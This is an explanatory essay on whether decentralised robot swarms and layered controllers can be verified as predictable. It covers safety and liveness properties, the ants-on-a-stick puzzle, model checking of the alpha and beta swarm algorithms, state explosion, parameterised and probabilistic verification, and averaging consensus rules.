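# Can decentralised, bottom-up control systems be made predictable enough to trust?

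## What a bottom-up control system is and what it means to trust one

A control system turns what a machine senses into what the machine does. Most engineered control systems have a centre, such as a flight computer, a dispatcher or a main program, that gathers the readings and issues the orders. A bottom-up, or decentralised, control system has no centre. Each part acts on the limited information it can sense or receive, and the behaviour of the whole system results from many parts acting at once. Engineers like this arrangement because the system can keep working when some parts break. The difficulty is that the designer writes instructions for the individual parts but is responsible for how the whole system behaves.

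Bottom-up control systems take two forms. One is the robot swarm, a large group of similar robots with no leader. A flock of starlings is a familiar comparison, since the birds turn together though none leads or has a plan of the flock's shape. *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) describes robots that choose their next action from local sensing and perhaps a few messages from neighbours. The swarm's behaviour results from how the robots interact with each other and their surroundings. According to *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026), this behaviour tends to pass through phases as the task and environment change rather than keep one fixed pattern. Winfield and colleagues list search and rescue, farming and environmental monitoring among the likely uses, though they knew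 of no commercial deployment when they wrote.

The other form operates within a single machine. Several control layers run side by side, each a complete path from sensing to action, and no central module chooses among them. A person does something similar when walking down a busy street while talking on the telephone, managing kerbs and avoiding lamp posts without interrupting the conversation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots this way, with a low layer that avoids obstacles and higher layers for more abstract tasks.

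A *local rule* specifies what one component does, given only what it can sense or receive. *Global behaviour* is what the whole system does over time, as an outside observer would describe it. *Emergent behaviour* is global behaviour that no single component's rule specifies and that arises from components interacting with each other and with the environment. For example, a starling's local rule could be to stay near its neighbours without touching them. The flock's movement as a wheeling cloud is global behaviour, and it is emergent because the rule doesn't specify that the birds form a cloud.

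Trusting a system means trusting it to do, or not to do, something in particular. Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) divides what must be proved about programs running at the same time into two kinds of statement. A *safety property* states that something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* states that something good eventually does. Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) gives the example of a road junction. The lights must never show green in both directions, and a red light must eventually turn green. A junction needs both properties, because lights that stay red forever are safe but let no one through. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "The light eventually turns green" is a liveness property, but "the light turns green within two minutes" is a safety property, because an observer with a watch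 can identify the moment the system violates it.

### Four things "predictable" can mean

People who disagree about whether decentralised systems are predictable often mean different things by "predictable". In *Ants on a Stick*, the mathematician Su presents a puzzle small enough to show these differences. One hundred ants land on a metre-long stick, each facing left or right, and walk at one metre a minute. They have no leader and follow one local rule, which is that when two ants meet, both turn round. An ant that reaches an end falls off.

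"Predictable" may refer to the exact course of events, such as which ant is where at each second. Predicting that requires knowing precisely how the ants started, and small differences at the start matter. *Puzzled* (Winkler, 2013) describes a version with 25 ants on a stick, with Alice in the middle. The ants always stay in the same order, and the number facing west stays constant because each collision turns one ant west and one east. So if 12 ants face west at the start, the 12 nearest the west end will fall off that end, and Alice, the thirteenth, will fall off the east end. If one other east-facing ant is turned round at the start, even the one at the far tip of the stick, 13 ants face west and Alice falls off the west end instead.

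Predictability may also refer to a property that holds on every run. However the hundred ants start, the stick is empty within one minute. When two ants meet and turn round, the resulting positions and directions are the same as if they had walked straight through each other. If we ignore which ant is which, we can therefore treat every ant as walking straight on, with at most a metre to go. The stick is certain to empty within a minute even though the course the ants take is unpredictable.

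A third meaning is that we can give the probability of an event. If each of Winkler's ants faces east or west at random, Alice has about a 58% chance of falling off the end she first faces. She does so whenever at least 12 of the other 24 ants face her way. Exactly 12 do in about 16% of cases, and more than 12 do in half of the remaining cases, or about 42% of the total.

Finally, there is statistical regularity, a pattern that holds across many runs but doesn't guarantee the result of any single one. Over many random scatterings of the hundred ants, the stick takes an average of 100/101 of a minute to clear, a little over 59 seconds, but in any one run it may clear much sooner.

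Swarm engineers mostly work with the last two. Winfield, Harper and Nembrini, in *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, define reliability as the probability that a system operates without failure. They add that a swarm's task is often finished only in a statistical sense. Robots that have gathered scattered objects into a heap usually cannot detect that they are done, and if left running they may break up the heap and rebuild it elsewhere. A statistical description is good enough for many purposes. When robots clear an oil spill, for example, it doesn't matter which robot collects which litre, and the customer may only want to know the average rate of collection. But when a failure would injure someone, an average is a poor substitute for a property that holds on every run.

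However, such a property is guaranteed only if the premises of its proof hold. The proof about the ants assumes that they all walk at the same speed and turn instantly, and if one ant stands still, the stick never empties.

### The objection to the word "emerges"

The best-known complaint against bottom-up control concerns layered systems rather than swarms. Brooks and his followers claimed that a robot's overall behaviour emerges from simple behaviours once the robot is in its environment. *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998) objects that "the very term 'emerges' suggests" that the link from the parts and their surroundings to the whole "is not understandable". It also says that engineering such an agent for a specific task is very hard, because there is "no principled methodology" for it, only experiment, trial and error. The difficulty grows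 with the number of layers. Designers had built effective agents with fewer than about ten, but with many more the interactions became too complex to follow.

It is wrong to call emergent behaviour "not understandable", which is a stronger claim than "not understood". The empty stick is emergent by any ordinary standard, since an ant's rule covers only what to do on meeting another ant, yet anyone can follow the proof. The complaint about method is harder to dismiss, because the proof depends on a trick that somebody happened to see. If the rule were changed so that ants paused for a second when they met, the trick would no longer apply as it stands. The designer would need a new argument and would have no set method for finding one.

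Defenders of swarms have conceded much of this. Winfield and colleagues argued in their study of safety-critical systems that a system relying on emergence should in principle be no harder to validate than any other complex system, but they also reported that most of the tools needed did not exist. Some twenty-eight years after the *Roadmap*, *Designing Trustworthy Robot Swarms for Real-World Applications* (Hauert, 2026) still lists systematic ways of engineering emergent behaviour among what the field has to develop. Hauert also wants swarms to exchange information globally or nearly so, which departs somewhat from the original idea. The objection is best read as a demand for methods. The methods now available have to be judged against that demand case by case, starting with model checking, which automatically examines every possible run.

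### Central controllers fail too

Holding decentralised systems to a standard that centralised ones do not meet would be unfair. A centralised system has at least one *single point of failure*, a component whose loss stops everything, and designers do not always know where it is. *How one Manhattan power room took down FAA air traffic control* (Horn, 2026) reconstructs an example from 17 September 1991, when controllers at New York's regional radar centre and its three main airports lost radar feeds, primary radios and automated handoff links at the same moment, with aircraft on approach. Every landline the Federal Aviation Administration used in the area, including backups, ran through equipment powered from one room in a Manhattan telephone building. The room's rectifiers had tripped more than six hours earlier, but batteries kept the voltage steady and hid the fault until they ran flat.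 The failure cancelled or delayed 1,174 flights.

That was a shared power supply, not a shared decision-maker. A drone light show is a closer example of a shared decision-maker, because every aircraft flies part of one script and has no local rule for detecting that the script is wrong. At a show in Orlando on 21 December 2024, several drones lost control and came down fast, and one seriously injured a child, according to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* by the NTSB, the American transport accident investigator. Fox News quoted the report as finding that the file with the final flight paths "had not been sent" and that the centre of the show was out of alignment.

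Winfield, Harper and Nembrini argued that a swarm is almost automatically fault-tolerant because it has no commander to lose. They tested the claim on paper, with a swarm designed to surround an object, such as a chemical hazard, while its robots stay in radio contact. They considered six faults that a robot might suffer and five things that the swarm must do. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm, nine had minor effects and six were serious. A partly broken robot can do more harm than a dead one. If a robot dies completely, the others treat it as an obstacle and go round it. The worst case is a robot whose motors fail while its radio still works, because the others still count it as a member and stay near it, which holds the swarm in place. Robots that run the same program also share every mistake in it, and having no commander does not prevent this kind of common failure.

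### What the rules settle and what the agents settle

*Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) offers a useful division for deciding which global properties a designer can hope to guarantee. It draws this division from an electronic market, where traders submit offers to buy and sell, software matches the offers by fixed rules, and no participant controls the others.

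Some properties follow from those rules alone, whether the traders are clever, foolish or malicious. Once the software has processed the orders, the highest offer to buy is always below the lowest offer to sell, and every trade matches the orders with the highest priority at that moment.

Other properties depend on what the traders do under the rules. When news breaks, a fast trader can accept an outdated offer before its owner can withdraw it, which is called sniping. Rules that process orders one at a time, as they arrive, make sniping possible, but how much of it occurs depends on who is trading and how fast they are. Some exchanges could instead collect orders for a short interval and match them together, which would remove most of the advantage of speed. The hope is that people who post offers will then post more of them at better prices. They may well do so, but that depends on how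 traders react to the change, and nobody can derive it from the matching rules.

Inverso and colleagues add regularities that researchers know only from data. In financial markets, past returns are of little use for forecasting the direction of the next price move, but the average effect of a large order is regular enough to write as a formula. It grows roughly with the square root of the order's size, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far.

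The division also applies to robots, with one adjustment. A market's firm guarantees come from the matching software, which every order must pass through. A swarm has no central point like this, so any guarantee about it must follow from the robots' own rules. The designer writes those rules, whereas an exchange does not choose its traders' strategies. The designer still cannot control the environment, faults or, where robots learn, what they learn.

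### Whether emergence lies in the system or in the observer

There is an older quarrel behind all this, over whether "emergent" describes a system at all or only the state of mind of the person watching it. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, set it out with six agents that move round a circle, evenly spaced and at constant speed. Four quite different mechanisms would produce that sight:

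- The six are parts of one rigid turning object, like the ducks on a merry-go-round. There is no emergence here.
- Outside forces or a fixed script carry each agent round, and none reacts to another. Vega and Nowzari call this *nominal* emergence.
- Each agent has a sensor that registers only whether another agent is in view ahead. It turns hard one way if so and hard the other way if not. This is *weak* emergence, and the circle forms from the interaction.
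- Each agent runs a controller that somebody designed to make a circle, keeping its place relative to a centre and to its neighbours. They class this too as weak emergence but decline to call it a swarm.

The distinction between nominal and weak emergence is exact. In the nominal case, an agent's motion depends on its own state, its own control input and time, ṗᵢ = fᵢ(pᵢ, uᵢ, t). In the weak case, P, the states of all the agents, replaces the single state pᵢ. (*Strong* emergence, usually illustrated by consciousness, would be a property that nobody could reduce to the parts.) But an observer who sees only the six moving dots cannot tell which equation governs them, so Vega and Nowzari conclude that the classification depends on what the observer knows.

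Some of the researchers they review disagree, and call a property emergent if it is new in kind compared with the parts, whether or not it surprises anyone. Others define emergence by surprise. As the complexity scientist Carlos Gershenson has pointed out, that makes emergence "a measure of our ignorance" that shrinks as we learn. It also makes predictable emergent behaviour a contradiction in terms, so Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge's conclusion follows from the definition alone. That seems a good reason to define the word by rules and interactions instead. The empty stick then remains emergent even after the proof. This definition also means disagreeing slightly with Vega and Nowzari over their last case, where the circle does not count as emergent because it is written into every controller.

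The same motion can come from different mechanisms, and that matters more than the choice of word. Vega and Nowzari stress that systems which look alike under controlled conditions can behave very differently when something disturbs them. Suppose someone pushes one of the six agents off the circle. If the six are parts of a rigid ring, the whole ring shifts. If each follows a script, the other five carry on as before. If each steers by what is in view, its neighbours change course, and the circle may or may not form again. However much film of the undisturbed circle an observer watched, they could not predict which of these would happen.

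## Checking every possible run of a swarm

*Model checking* covers every run of a swarm that could take place, not only those captured on film. An engineer writes a finite description of the system, listing the states it can be in and the steps it can take from each one, and specifies a property that the system ought to have. A program called a model checker then follows every path from every starting state. It returns "true" if the property holds on all of them. Otherwise, it returns "false" and prints a counterexample, which is a path on which the property fails.

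Each robot in a swarm runs a short program, which makes swarms look like good candidates for exhaustive checking, but every extra robot multiplies the number of joint states. Dixon, Winfield and colleagues encountered both facts in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2012), where they used NuSMV, an open-source model checker, to check whether a rule that engineers had already run on real robots always keeps a swarm together.

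### The alpha algorithm on a grid

The rule is the *alpha algorithm*, which Nembrini set out in a 2005 thesis. Its purpose is to keep a group of moving robots in one loose cluster, using short-range radio and no leader. Each robot follows these local rules:

- Drive forward, and avoid anything in the way.
- Keep broadcasting "Are you there?" and count the replies. If the number of neighbours falls below a threshold, α, turn through 180 degrees.
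- When the number of neighbours recovers, turn in a random direction.

The 180-degree turn brings back a robot that is leaving, and the random turn stops the swarm from collapsing in on itself.

Real robots have infinitely many possible positions, but a model checker needs a finite number, so Dixon and colleagues placed the robots on a square grid with at most one to a square. Each robot faces north, south, east or west and moves one square at a time. The grid wraps round, so a robot that drives off the top edge reappears at the bottom. Radio reaches the eight surrounding squares. With α set to 1, a robot counts as connected if at least one other robot is in range. All the robots start out connected.

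The property is that every robot is connected infinitely often, so a robot may lose contact with the others as long as it always regains it later. This is a liveness property, and no recording of a run could refute it, because the robot might reconnect after the recording ends. A model checker can refute it because the model has finitely many states. If a path returns to an earlier state, the swarm can repeat the same loop forever, and a loop in which some robot never connects is a counterexample.

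Dixon and colleagues also had to decide how to time the robots' steps relative to one another. They tried four timing arrangements, with two robots on grids from 5×5 to 8×8 and three robots on 5×5 and 6×6 grids. Grid size never changed the result.

| How the robots take their steps | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, on a shared clock | true | false |
| One at a time, in a fixed order | false | false |
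| One at a time, each once per round, in any order | false | false |
| In any order, provided no robot waits for ever | false | false |

The two robots that move in step succeed because they either stay together or meet again. If they face the same way, they drive off side by side. If they face different ways, they separate, both turn round, meet, and make new random turns.

### How three robots fail

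When three robots move in step on the 5×5 grid, the counterexample is short enough to follow by hand. The columns and rows are numbered from 0 to 4. Robots 1 and 2 start in column 0, at rows 0 and 1, both facing north. Robot 3 starts beside robot 1, in column 1 at row 0, facing south.

At the first step, robots 1 and 2 move up to rows 1 and 2. Robot 3 moves down off the bottom edge and reappears at row 4. It is now two rows from each of the others, counting across the edge, and its radio reaches only one row. At the second step, robot 3 turns back and moves to row 0, facing north, but the other two have moved on to rows 2 and 3. All three then drive north at the same speed, so the gap never closes. Five steps later they are back on the same squares, so the loop can repeat for ever.

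Every robot has followed its rules. Robot 3 turned back when it lost contact. Robots 1 and 2 did not turn because they were still in contact with each other, and one neighbour is enough when α is 1.

Robot 3 would also trail two rows behind on an infinite grid, so the wrap-around does not cause the failure. Dixon and colleagues proved that, for robots moving in step, a failure of this kind on one grid also occurs on every larger grid. Their proof does not cover successes, so the "true" result for two robots is established only for the grids they checked.

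Changing the settings did not fix the problem. A swarm of three robots still failed when the radio range was doubled. With α raised to 2, so that each robot needed both of the others in range, the swarm failed in a new way. All three robots ended up driving north, each looking for a second neighbour it never reached.

The flaw is that each robot counts only its own neighbours, and that number doesn't show whether the swarm is about to split. The swarm can be drawn as a set of points, one for each robot, with a line between any two in radio contact. A line is called a *bridge* if removing it would split the drawing in two, and a point with the same property is called a *cut vertex*. When a bridge breaks, the swarm splits, but the robot at each end loses only one neighbour. Suppose α is 5 and a single link joins two clusters of twenty robots. If the link breaks, the robots at its ends still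 have plenty of neighbours, so no robot turns round and the clusters drift apart.

In Nembrini's repair, the *beta algorithm*, robots tell each other who their neighbours are. *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) gives a simplified version of the rules. When a robot loses contact with another, it counts how many of its remaining neighbours still have the lost robot in range. If the count is below a threshold, β, it turns back. In the three-robot case with β at 1, robots 1 and 2 both lose robot 3, neither has a neighbour still in contact with it, and both turn round to meet it. The rule is still local, but each robot now needs more information from its neighbours than a signal that they are present.

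Nembrini had described the bridge problem years before anyone ran the model checker, so the check found nothing new about the algorithm. It did produce the smallest case and an exact sequence of moves, which Dixon and colleagues then reproduced in a simulation. They also pointed out a weakness in the property they were checking. Four robots could split into two pairs that never meet again, and the model checker could still return "true" because every robot would be connected infinitely often.

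### The verdict depends on who moves when

The same two robots, with the same rules, pass the check if they move together and fail if they take turns. Dixon and colleagues had expected the loosest arrangement, in which robots step in any order, to be the most realistic, because real robots share no clock and their motors differ slightly. But in that model one robot may take hundreds of steps before another takes its first. In one counterexample, the first robot drives west forever and the second drives south forever, and they step in an order that never brings them within range of each other.

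Dixon and colleagues settled on the shared clock because real robots move at nearly the same speed and check their radio several times per step, so two that lose contact react at almost the same moment. The argument is sensible, but the one "true" in their table then depends on the hardware behaving this way, which the model checker did not verify and which a robot's failing battery could prevent.

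In *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*, Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015) modelled the same algorithm without the shared clock, because a shared clock lets two robots facing each other swap squares, which solid robots cannot do. They also modelled the rules in more detail, and reached different verdicts on some of the properties that Dixon and colleagues had checked.

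Both groups' software worked correctly, but each model differs from real robots in some way, and the result depends on how. A model between the extremes, in which robots' speeds may differ by at most a few per cent, would probably serve designers better. *Substrate-Timing-Independence for Meta-State Stability of Distributed Robotic Swarms* (2025) moves towards this by giving each change of state a duration plus or minus an error. The designer then has to find out how large the error can grow before the property fails.

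A model can differ from the real robots in more than timing. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025), which deals with robots running the ROS 2 software framework, warns against treating bulky robots as points with no size. It also lists as an open question how to ensure that the code on a robot matches the checked model.

### How fast the numbers grow

Dixon and colleagues kept to two and three robots because they had to. On an n×n grid, one robot can be in any of n × n squares, facing any of four ways, in one of two modes (driving normally, or heading back to find the swarm). For r robots the number of joint states is therefore

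(n × n × 4 × 2)^r.

On a 5×5 grid, one robot has 200 states, two have 40,000 and three have 8,000,000. This exponential growth in the number of states as components are added is called *state explosion*. Enlarging the grid has a smaller effect than adding a robot. Three robots on an 8×8 grid have about 134 million states, while each further robot on the 5×5 grid multiplies the total by 200. A computer a thousand times faster could therefore check only one more robot in the same time. Simulation studies of the alpha algorithm typically use 40 robots, which would have about 10^108 joint states on the 8×8 grid.

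The order of events is a further source of growth. Inverso and colleagues illustrate it with traders who each carry out a fixed list of actions, while the lists mingle in any order. Three traders with four actions each make twelve actions in all. An order is settled once we have chosen which four of the twelve places belong to the first trader and which four of the remaining eight belong to the second, so the number of orders is

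12! / (4! × 4! × 4!) = 34,650.

Add one trader and one action each, and the number becomes 20!/(5!)^4 = 11,732,745,024, about 340,000 times as many.

A model checker does not have to follow every order of actions separately, because it can merge orders that lead to the same state. If the state depended only on how many actions each trader had completed, three traders with four actions each would have only 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 joint states, since each could have completed from zero to four actions. But in a market, whoever arrives first takes the cheap offer, so the order affects the state and far fewer orders merge. The same is true when robots compete for the same square.

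Engineers can reduce the number of states they have to check. The alpha algorithm doesn't use absolute position, so shifting the whole swarm three squares east or turning it to face another way changes nothing relevant. Antuña and colleagues therefore fixed one robot as the reference and recorded the others relative to it. For three robots, this cut the time for one check on a 6×6 grid from almost ten hours to seven minutes, and raised the largest grid they could check from 8×8 to 16×16. Growth is still exponential as robots are added. On the 5×5 grid, their method divides the number of states by 100, but adding a robot multiplies it by 200.

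### Swarms of any size

Proving that a swarm of three robots works correctly doesn't prove that a swarm of four will. Kouvaros and Lomuscio give the example of a rule that keeps ten flying robots in formation but breaks down when an eleventh joins. Swarm designers often don't know how many robots will be working, since some will fail and users may add others. They therefore need a single proof that holds for every number of robots. Esparza explains in *Keeping a Crowd Safe* that checking sizes one by one covers only finitely many of them.

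Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, proved that no algorithm can do this for every system. According to *Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games (Long Version)* (2025), their proof uses a single agent whose description depends on a number n. Roughly, the proof turns any computer program into a family of systems, where the nth system runs the program for n steps and raises an alarm if it finishes in that time. Each system is finite, so a model checker can check it. But to check that no system in the family ever raises the alarm, an algorithm would have to decide whether the program ever finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs.

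The agent in this proof needs memory that grows with n, whereas a swarm robot runs the same small program whether it has five companions or five hundred. So the theorem rules out a universal method, but not methods for particular kinds of system. Esparza surveys one such kind, crowds of identical finite-state components without individual identities, and how hard it is to decide whether any of them can reach an unsafe state. Other researchers have found solvable cases by restricting how components communicate, for instance to passing a token round a ring.

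Small additions to a system can make verification undecidable again. *Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games* notes that when agents have identities, even simple properties are often undecidable. *Parameterized Reachability for Register Machines with Data* (2026) studies components that store data from an unlimited range of values, and proves one version of the problem undecidable with just two shared and two private memory registers. A designer who wants a guarantee for any number of robots therefore has a reason to leave identities and unbounded data out of the local rules.

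### Finding a size that settles all larger sizes

In some systems, checking a property up to a certain number of agents, called a *cutoff*, is enough to establish it for every larger number. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) says that cutoffs are available for certain classes of system, but that the general problem remains out of reach for all but the simplest models.

*A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) starts from a single model that represents swarms of every size. The model tracks one or a few robots individually. For the others, it records only which states are occupied, without counting the robots in each. When one of these robots leaves a state, the model includes both the case where the state is now empty and the case where others remain in it.

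This list is finite however large the swarm, so a model checker can explore it. If the property holds in the abstract model, it holds for every swarm with more robots than the model follows individually. If it fails there, the result is inconclusive, because the failing path may be one that no actual swarm could produce. For example, the abstract model allows robots to keep leaving a state forever even though none arrive and the state never empties.

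Kouvaros and Lomuscio remove this uncertainty for one type of swarm model in their other 2015 paper, the one with the beta algorithm. In that model, adding robots can add possible behaviours but never remove them, so at some size the swarm already shows every behaviour that could affect whether the property holds. To find such a size, they build an abstract model of the kind just described and cut each path short once further repeats of a loop could not affect whether the property holds. They then count how many robots it would take to act out each remaining path. The largest count, plus the number of robots represented individually in the abstract model, gives the size. One ordinary check of whether the property holds at that size gives the result for that swarm and all larger ones. They call this number an *emergence threshold* because it is specific to one property, and keep "cutoff" for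 a number that works for every property.

The example is the simplified beta algorithm on a 5×5 grid with a radio range of one square. The property to check is that every robot knows it will eventually be connected to every other robot, directly or through intermediaries, and stay connected for ever. Here, a robot "knows" something if it is true in every situation consistent with the robot's own state. The bound is 16 robots and the property is false, so no swarm of 16 or more on that grid is certain to settle into one permanent cluster.

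This is impressive mathematics, because a single finite check covers infinitely many swarms, but it is weak evidence about the beta algorithm. Kouvaros and Lomuscio set β to 0, and a robot turns back only when a count of neighbours is less than β. A count can't be less than zero, so on that wording the repair that distinguishes beta from alpha is never triggered. The property is also far stricter than the one Dixon and colleagues used, which let robots drift away and return. The check itself would be very large, because sixteen robots have 100^16 = 10^32 joint states, counting only their squares and headings. Kouvaros and Lomuscio write that a model checker "would return false", but they give no running time and leave the software for future work.

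### Checking probabilities

Ordinary model checking treats likely and unlikely runs alike. *Probabilistic model checking* attaches a probability to each step and computes how likely a property is to hold. This suits swarms because rules such as "turn in a random direction" are probabilistic.

Konur, Dixon and Fisher, in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, applied this kind of checking to robots that forage for food. At any time, each robot is searching, grabbing an item, carrying it home, going home empty-handed or resting. The swarm uses energy to search and gains energy from food. They used a tool called PRISM, which could handle models with up to about 10 billion states. Four alpha robots on a 5×5 grid would be within that limit at 1.6 billion states, but adding a fifth would raise the total to 320 billion.

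To analyse larger swarms, of 100 to 500 robots, Konur and colleagues used a *counting abstraction*. The foraging robots are identical, so it matters only how many are searching, not which ones. A hundred robots with five states each have 5^100 joint states, a number with 70 digits. Recording only the number of robots in each state reduces this to 4,598,126 possibilities (ignoring the timers that limit how long a robot searches or rests). In one version of the task, in which robots search more when food is coming in, the probability that at least ten robots would be searching at any time after the first 2,000 seconds was 0.99.

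The model leaves out the robots' positions, so robots cannot get in each other's way, although they do in practice. It also replaces chance with averages. If 20 robots are searching and each has a one-in-ten chance of finding food, exactly two of them find it in the model. When the average is not a whole number, the model rounds it to the nearest whole robot. It therefore excludes the runs of bad luck that a real swarm might have.

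That affects what the computed probabilities mean. For example, the swarm has a computed probability of 0.59 of having at least its starting energy after 2,000 seconds. The calculation covers swarms of different sizes and every chance of finding food from 0 to 1. In the simulations, the swarm gained energy when that chance was above one half and lost energy when it was below. So 0.59 seems closer to the share of conditions in which the swarm keeps at least its starting energy than to its chance of doing so in any one deployment.

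Lomuscio and Pirovano (2018) later combined probabilistic behaviour with swarms of any size in *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*. They use the fact that in a large enough swarm, at least one robot will take almost any action available to it. They build a model in which every possible action happens at every step, then calculate how many robots a real swarm needs to match it with high enough probability.

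They tested this on robots that cover a floor the way ants do. Each square holds a number, and a robot moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest number and adds one to that number. On a 3×3 grid, 16 robots are enough to give at least a 25% chance of visiting every square within the time limit, and 51 are enough for 99%. On a 5×5 grid, the figures are 70 and 183. On a 10×10 grid, the calculation of the threshold ran out of time.

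These numbers look very large for such small floors, partly because the time limits are strict. A move takes three time steps in the model, so the limits of 7 and 13 steps give a robot just enough time to reach the farthest square if it makes no wrong turns. The method also finds a sufficient number, which may be well above the minimum.

### When more robots make things worse

The 2018 method handles only properties with a deadline. Lomuscio and Pirovano's *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2022) removes that restriction and also allows several types of robot in one swarm. Since the general problem is undecidable, their program returns "true", "false" or "fail", where "fail" means the program could not determine whether the property holds.

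In one of Lomuscio and Pirovano's examples, adding robots with sensors makes a mistake more likely, because any one of them can stop all the robots without sensors. The robots travel along a track and should stop between positions 19 and 21. Some have a position sensor that may be wrong by up to two units either way, with all five readings equally likely. A robot with a sensor stops when it reads 20 or more, then signals the robots without sensors to stop too. At position 18, one short of the target, it has a one-in-five chance of reading 20. If each robot with a sensor takes one reading there, the chance that at least one of n such robots stops too early is 1 − 0.8^n, which is 20% for one robot and 79% for seven. In the full model, Lomuscio and Pirovano found that as the number of robots with sensors grows without limit, the worst-case probability that a robot without one stops in the wrong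 place goes to 1.

The method guarantees upper limits on probabilities, which are most useful for safety when they limit the chance of failure. Lomuscio and Pirovano showed that a foraging swarm of any size has at most a 25% chance of bringing food home in fewer than four steps, but a limit on success offers little reassurance. Another of their examples limits failure. Any number of senders try to deliver messages over four channels while any number of jammers interfere. A transmission gets through 80% of the time on a clear channel and 30% on a jammed one, and the receiver accepts at most one per round. For six messages in 45 rounds, the chance that some message fails to arrive is at most 0.26%. This is also the chance of fewer than six successes in 45 attempts at 30% each, so the worst case is evidently one attempt per round on a channel that is always jammed.

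In 2022, following seven robots with sensors individually along the track required 15.7 million states and took about 16 minutes on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. The jamming model, which covers any number of agents, required about a million states and took less than five minutes even for 14 messages. But the abstract model can grow exponentially with the number of states each agent has, so it soon becomes too large to check when the robots are more complicated.

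### What is within reach now

Better tools have not removed this barrier. Inverso and colleagues, surveying the field in 2026, find that successful applications hardly go beyond fairly simple examples and proofs of concept. Even simplified models of ant colonies can become infeasible to verify after a few rounds, with each ant acting once per round. They suggest checking a small system exhaustively and simulating a large one. This takes less computation than checking both exhaustively, but it does not prove that results for the small system hold for the large one.

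Another response is to check only a sample of runs. *AS2FM* (2025), a tool for robots that use ROS 2, relies on *statistical model checking*, which simulates random runs of the model until there is enough statistical evidence that the property holds or fails. This scales much better than a full search, but it gives a confidence level instead of a proof, and it can miss very rare failures.

A third approach is to run the checks while the swarm is operating instead of at the design stage. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026), each robot's computer formally checks for collisions. It needs to consider only what could happen from the present situation, which is a tiny part of the full state space. In outdoor trials, the experimenters tried 140 times to force a collision. The robots detected every attempt, on average 3.2 seconds ahead,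 and avoided every collision. If the attempts were independent, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2%. According to the paper, delays and faults in real electronics can undo a guarantee that is sound in theory, so much of the work went into measuring how long each check took. Looking a few seconds ahead works for collisions because "no two robots collide" is a safety property. It would not have helped the third robot on the 5×5 grid, which never rejoined the others even though it did nothing wrong at any moment.

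## Choosing local rules that guarantee the overall result

Nembrini wrote the alpha algorithm first, and other researchers checked years later whether it always kept a swarm together. A designer can instead start from a class of rules whose global result is already proved, and use only those rules. One proof then covers systems of every size, so the designer doesn't have to count joint states or find a cutoff. The simplest rule of this kind makes a group agree on a number.

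### Agreement by averaging

Suppose several thermometers must settle on one temperature without a central computer, and each can exchange readings only with its neighbours. Agent i holds a value x_i, and at every step all the agents apply the same local rule:

x_i ← x_i + ε Σ_j (x_j − x_i)

The sum runs over agent i's neighbours j, and ε (epsilon) is a positive number called the step size. Each agent moves part of the way towards its neighbours.

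When the links run both ways and stay fixed, two conditions guarantee that all the values converge to a single number. The network must be connected, so that a chain of links joins any agent to any other, and ε must be less than 1/d, where d is the largest number of neighbours that any agent has. The reason for the limit on ε appears when we collect the terms. An agent with d_i neighbours moves to

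(1 − ε d_i) x_i + ε Σ_j x_j

This is a weighted average of the agent's own value and its neighbours' values, and every weight is positive as long as ε d_i is below 1. An average cannot lie outside the range of its inputs, so the highest value never rises and the lowest never falls. In a connected network, the lowest value affects its neighbours after one step, their neighbours after two, and eventually every agent. The range of values therefore shrinks by at least a fixed proportion every few steps. Since the links run both ways, each exchange adds to one agent's value what it subtracts from its neighbour's, so the total stays constant and the agents converge to the average of their starting values.

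John Tsitsiklis proved convergence for rules of this kind in his 1984 doctoral thesis at MIT, and Ali Jadbabaie, Jie Lin and Stephen Morse did so in 2003 for moving agents that steer by their neighbours' average heading. *Geometric Bounds for Convergence Rates of Averaging Algorithms* (2020) covers a more general case in which the weights may differ between agents and links may run one way. The weights must still be positive and sum to one, and every agent must be able to influence every other, directly or through intermediaries. With one-way links the agents still agree, but not necessarily on the average.

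Three thermometers, A, B and C, are linked in a row. They read 0, 4 and 20 degrees, an average of 8. B has two neighbours, so ε must be below 1/2, and we can use 1/4. At the first step, B's value rises by a quarter of (0 − 4) + (20 − 4), which is 3 degrees.

| Step | A | B | C | Gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 16 | 15 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.75 | 13.75 | 11.25 |
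| 3 | 3.81 | 7.94 | 12.25 | 8.44 |
| 4 | 4.84 | 7.98 | 11.17 | 6.33 |

The gap shrinks by a quarter at each step and falls below one degree at step 11, but it never reaches zero. *Finite-time and Asymptotic Convergence of Distributed Averaging and Maximizing Algorithms* (2012) proves a similar result for a family of averaging rules in which agents respond to the few others whose values are closest to their own. For almost all starting values, these agents do not reach exact agreement in finite time, unless the group is so small that everyone responds to everyone. A designer should therefore specify a tolerance and a deadline, such as "within one degree by step 11".

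With ε set to 1, the same three thermometers go from (0, 4, 20) to (4, 16, 4), then (16, −8, 16), then (−8, 40, −8), and the swings double at every step. The limit of 1/d is stricter than this row needs, since the row converges for any ε below 2/3. But a designer who knows only the maximum number of neighbours can rely on 1/d in any connected network.

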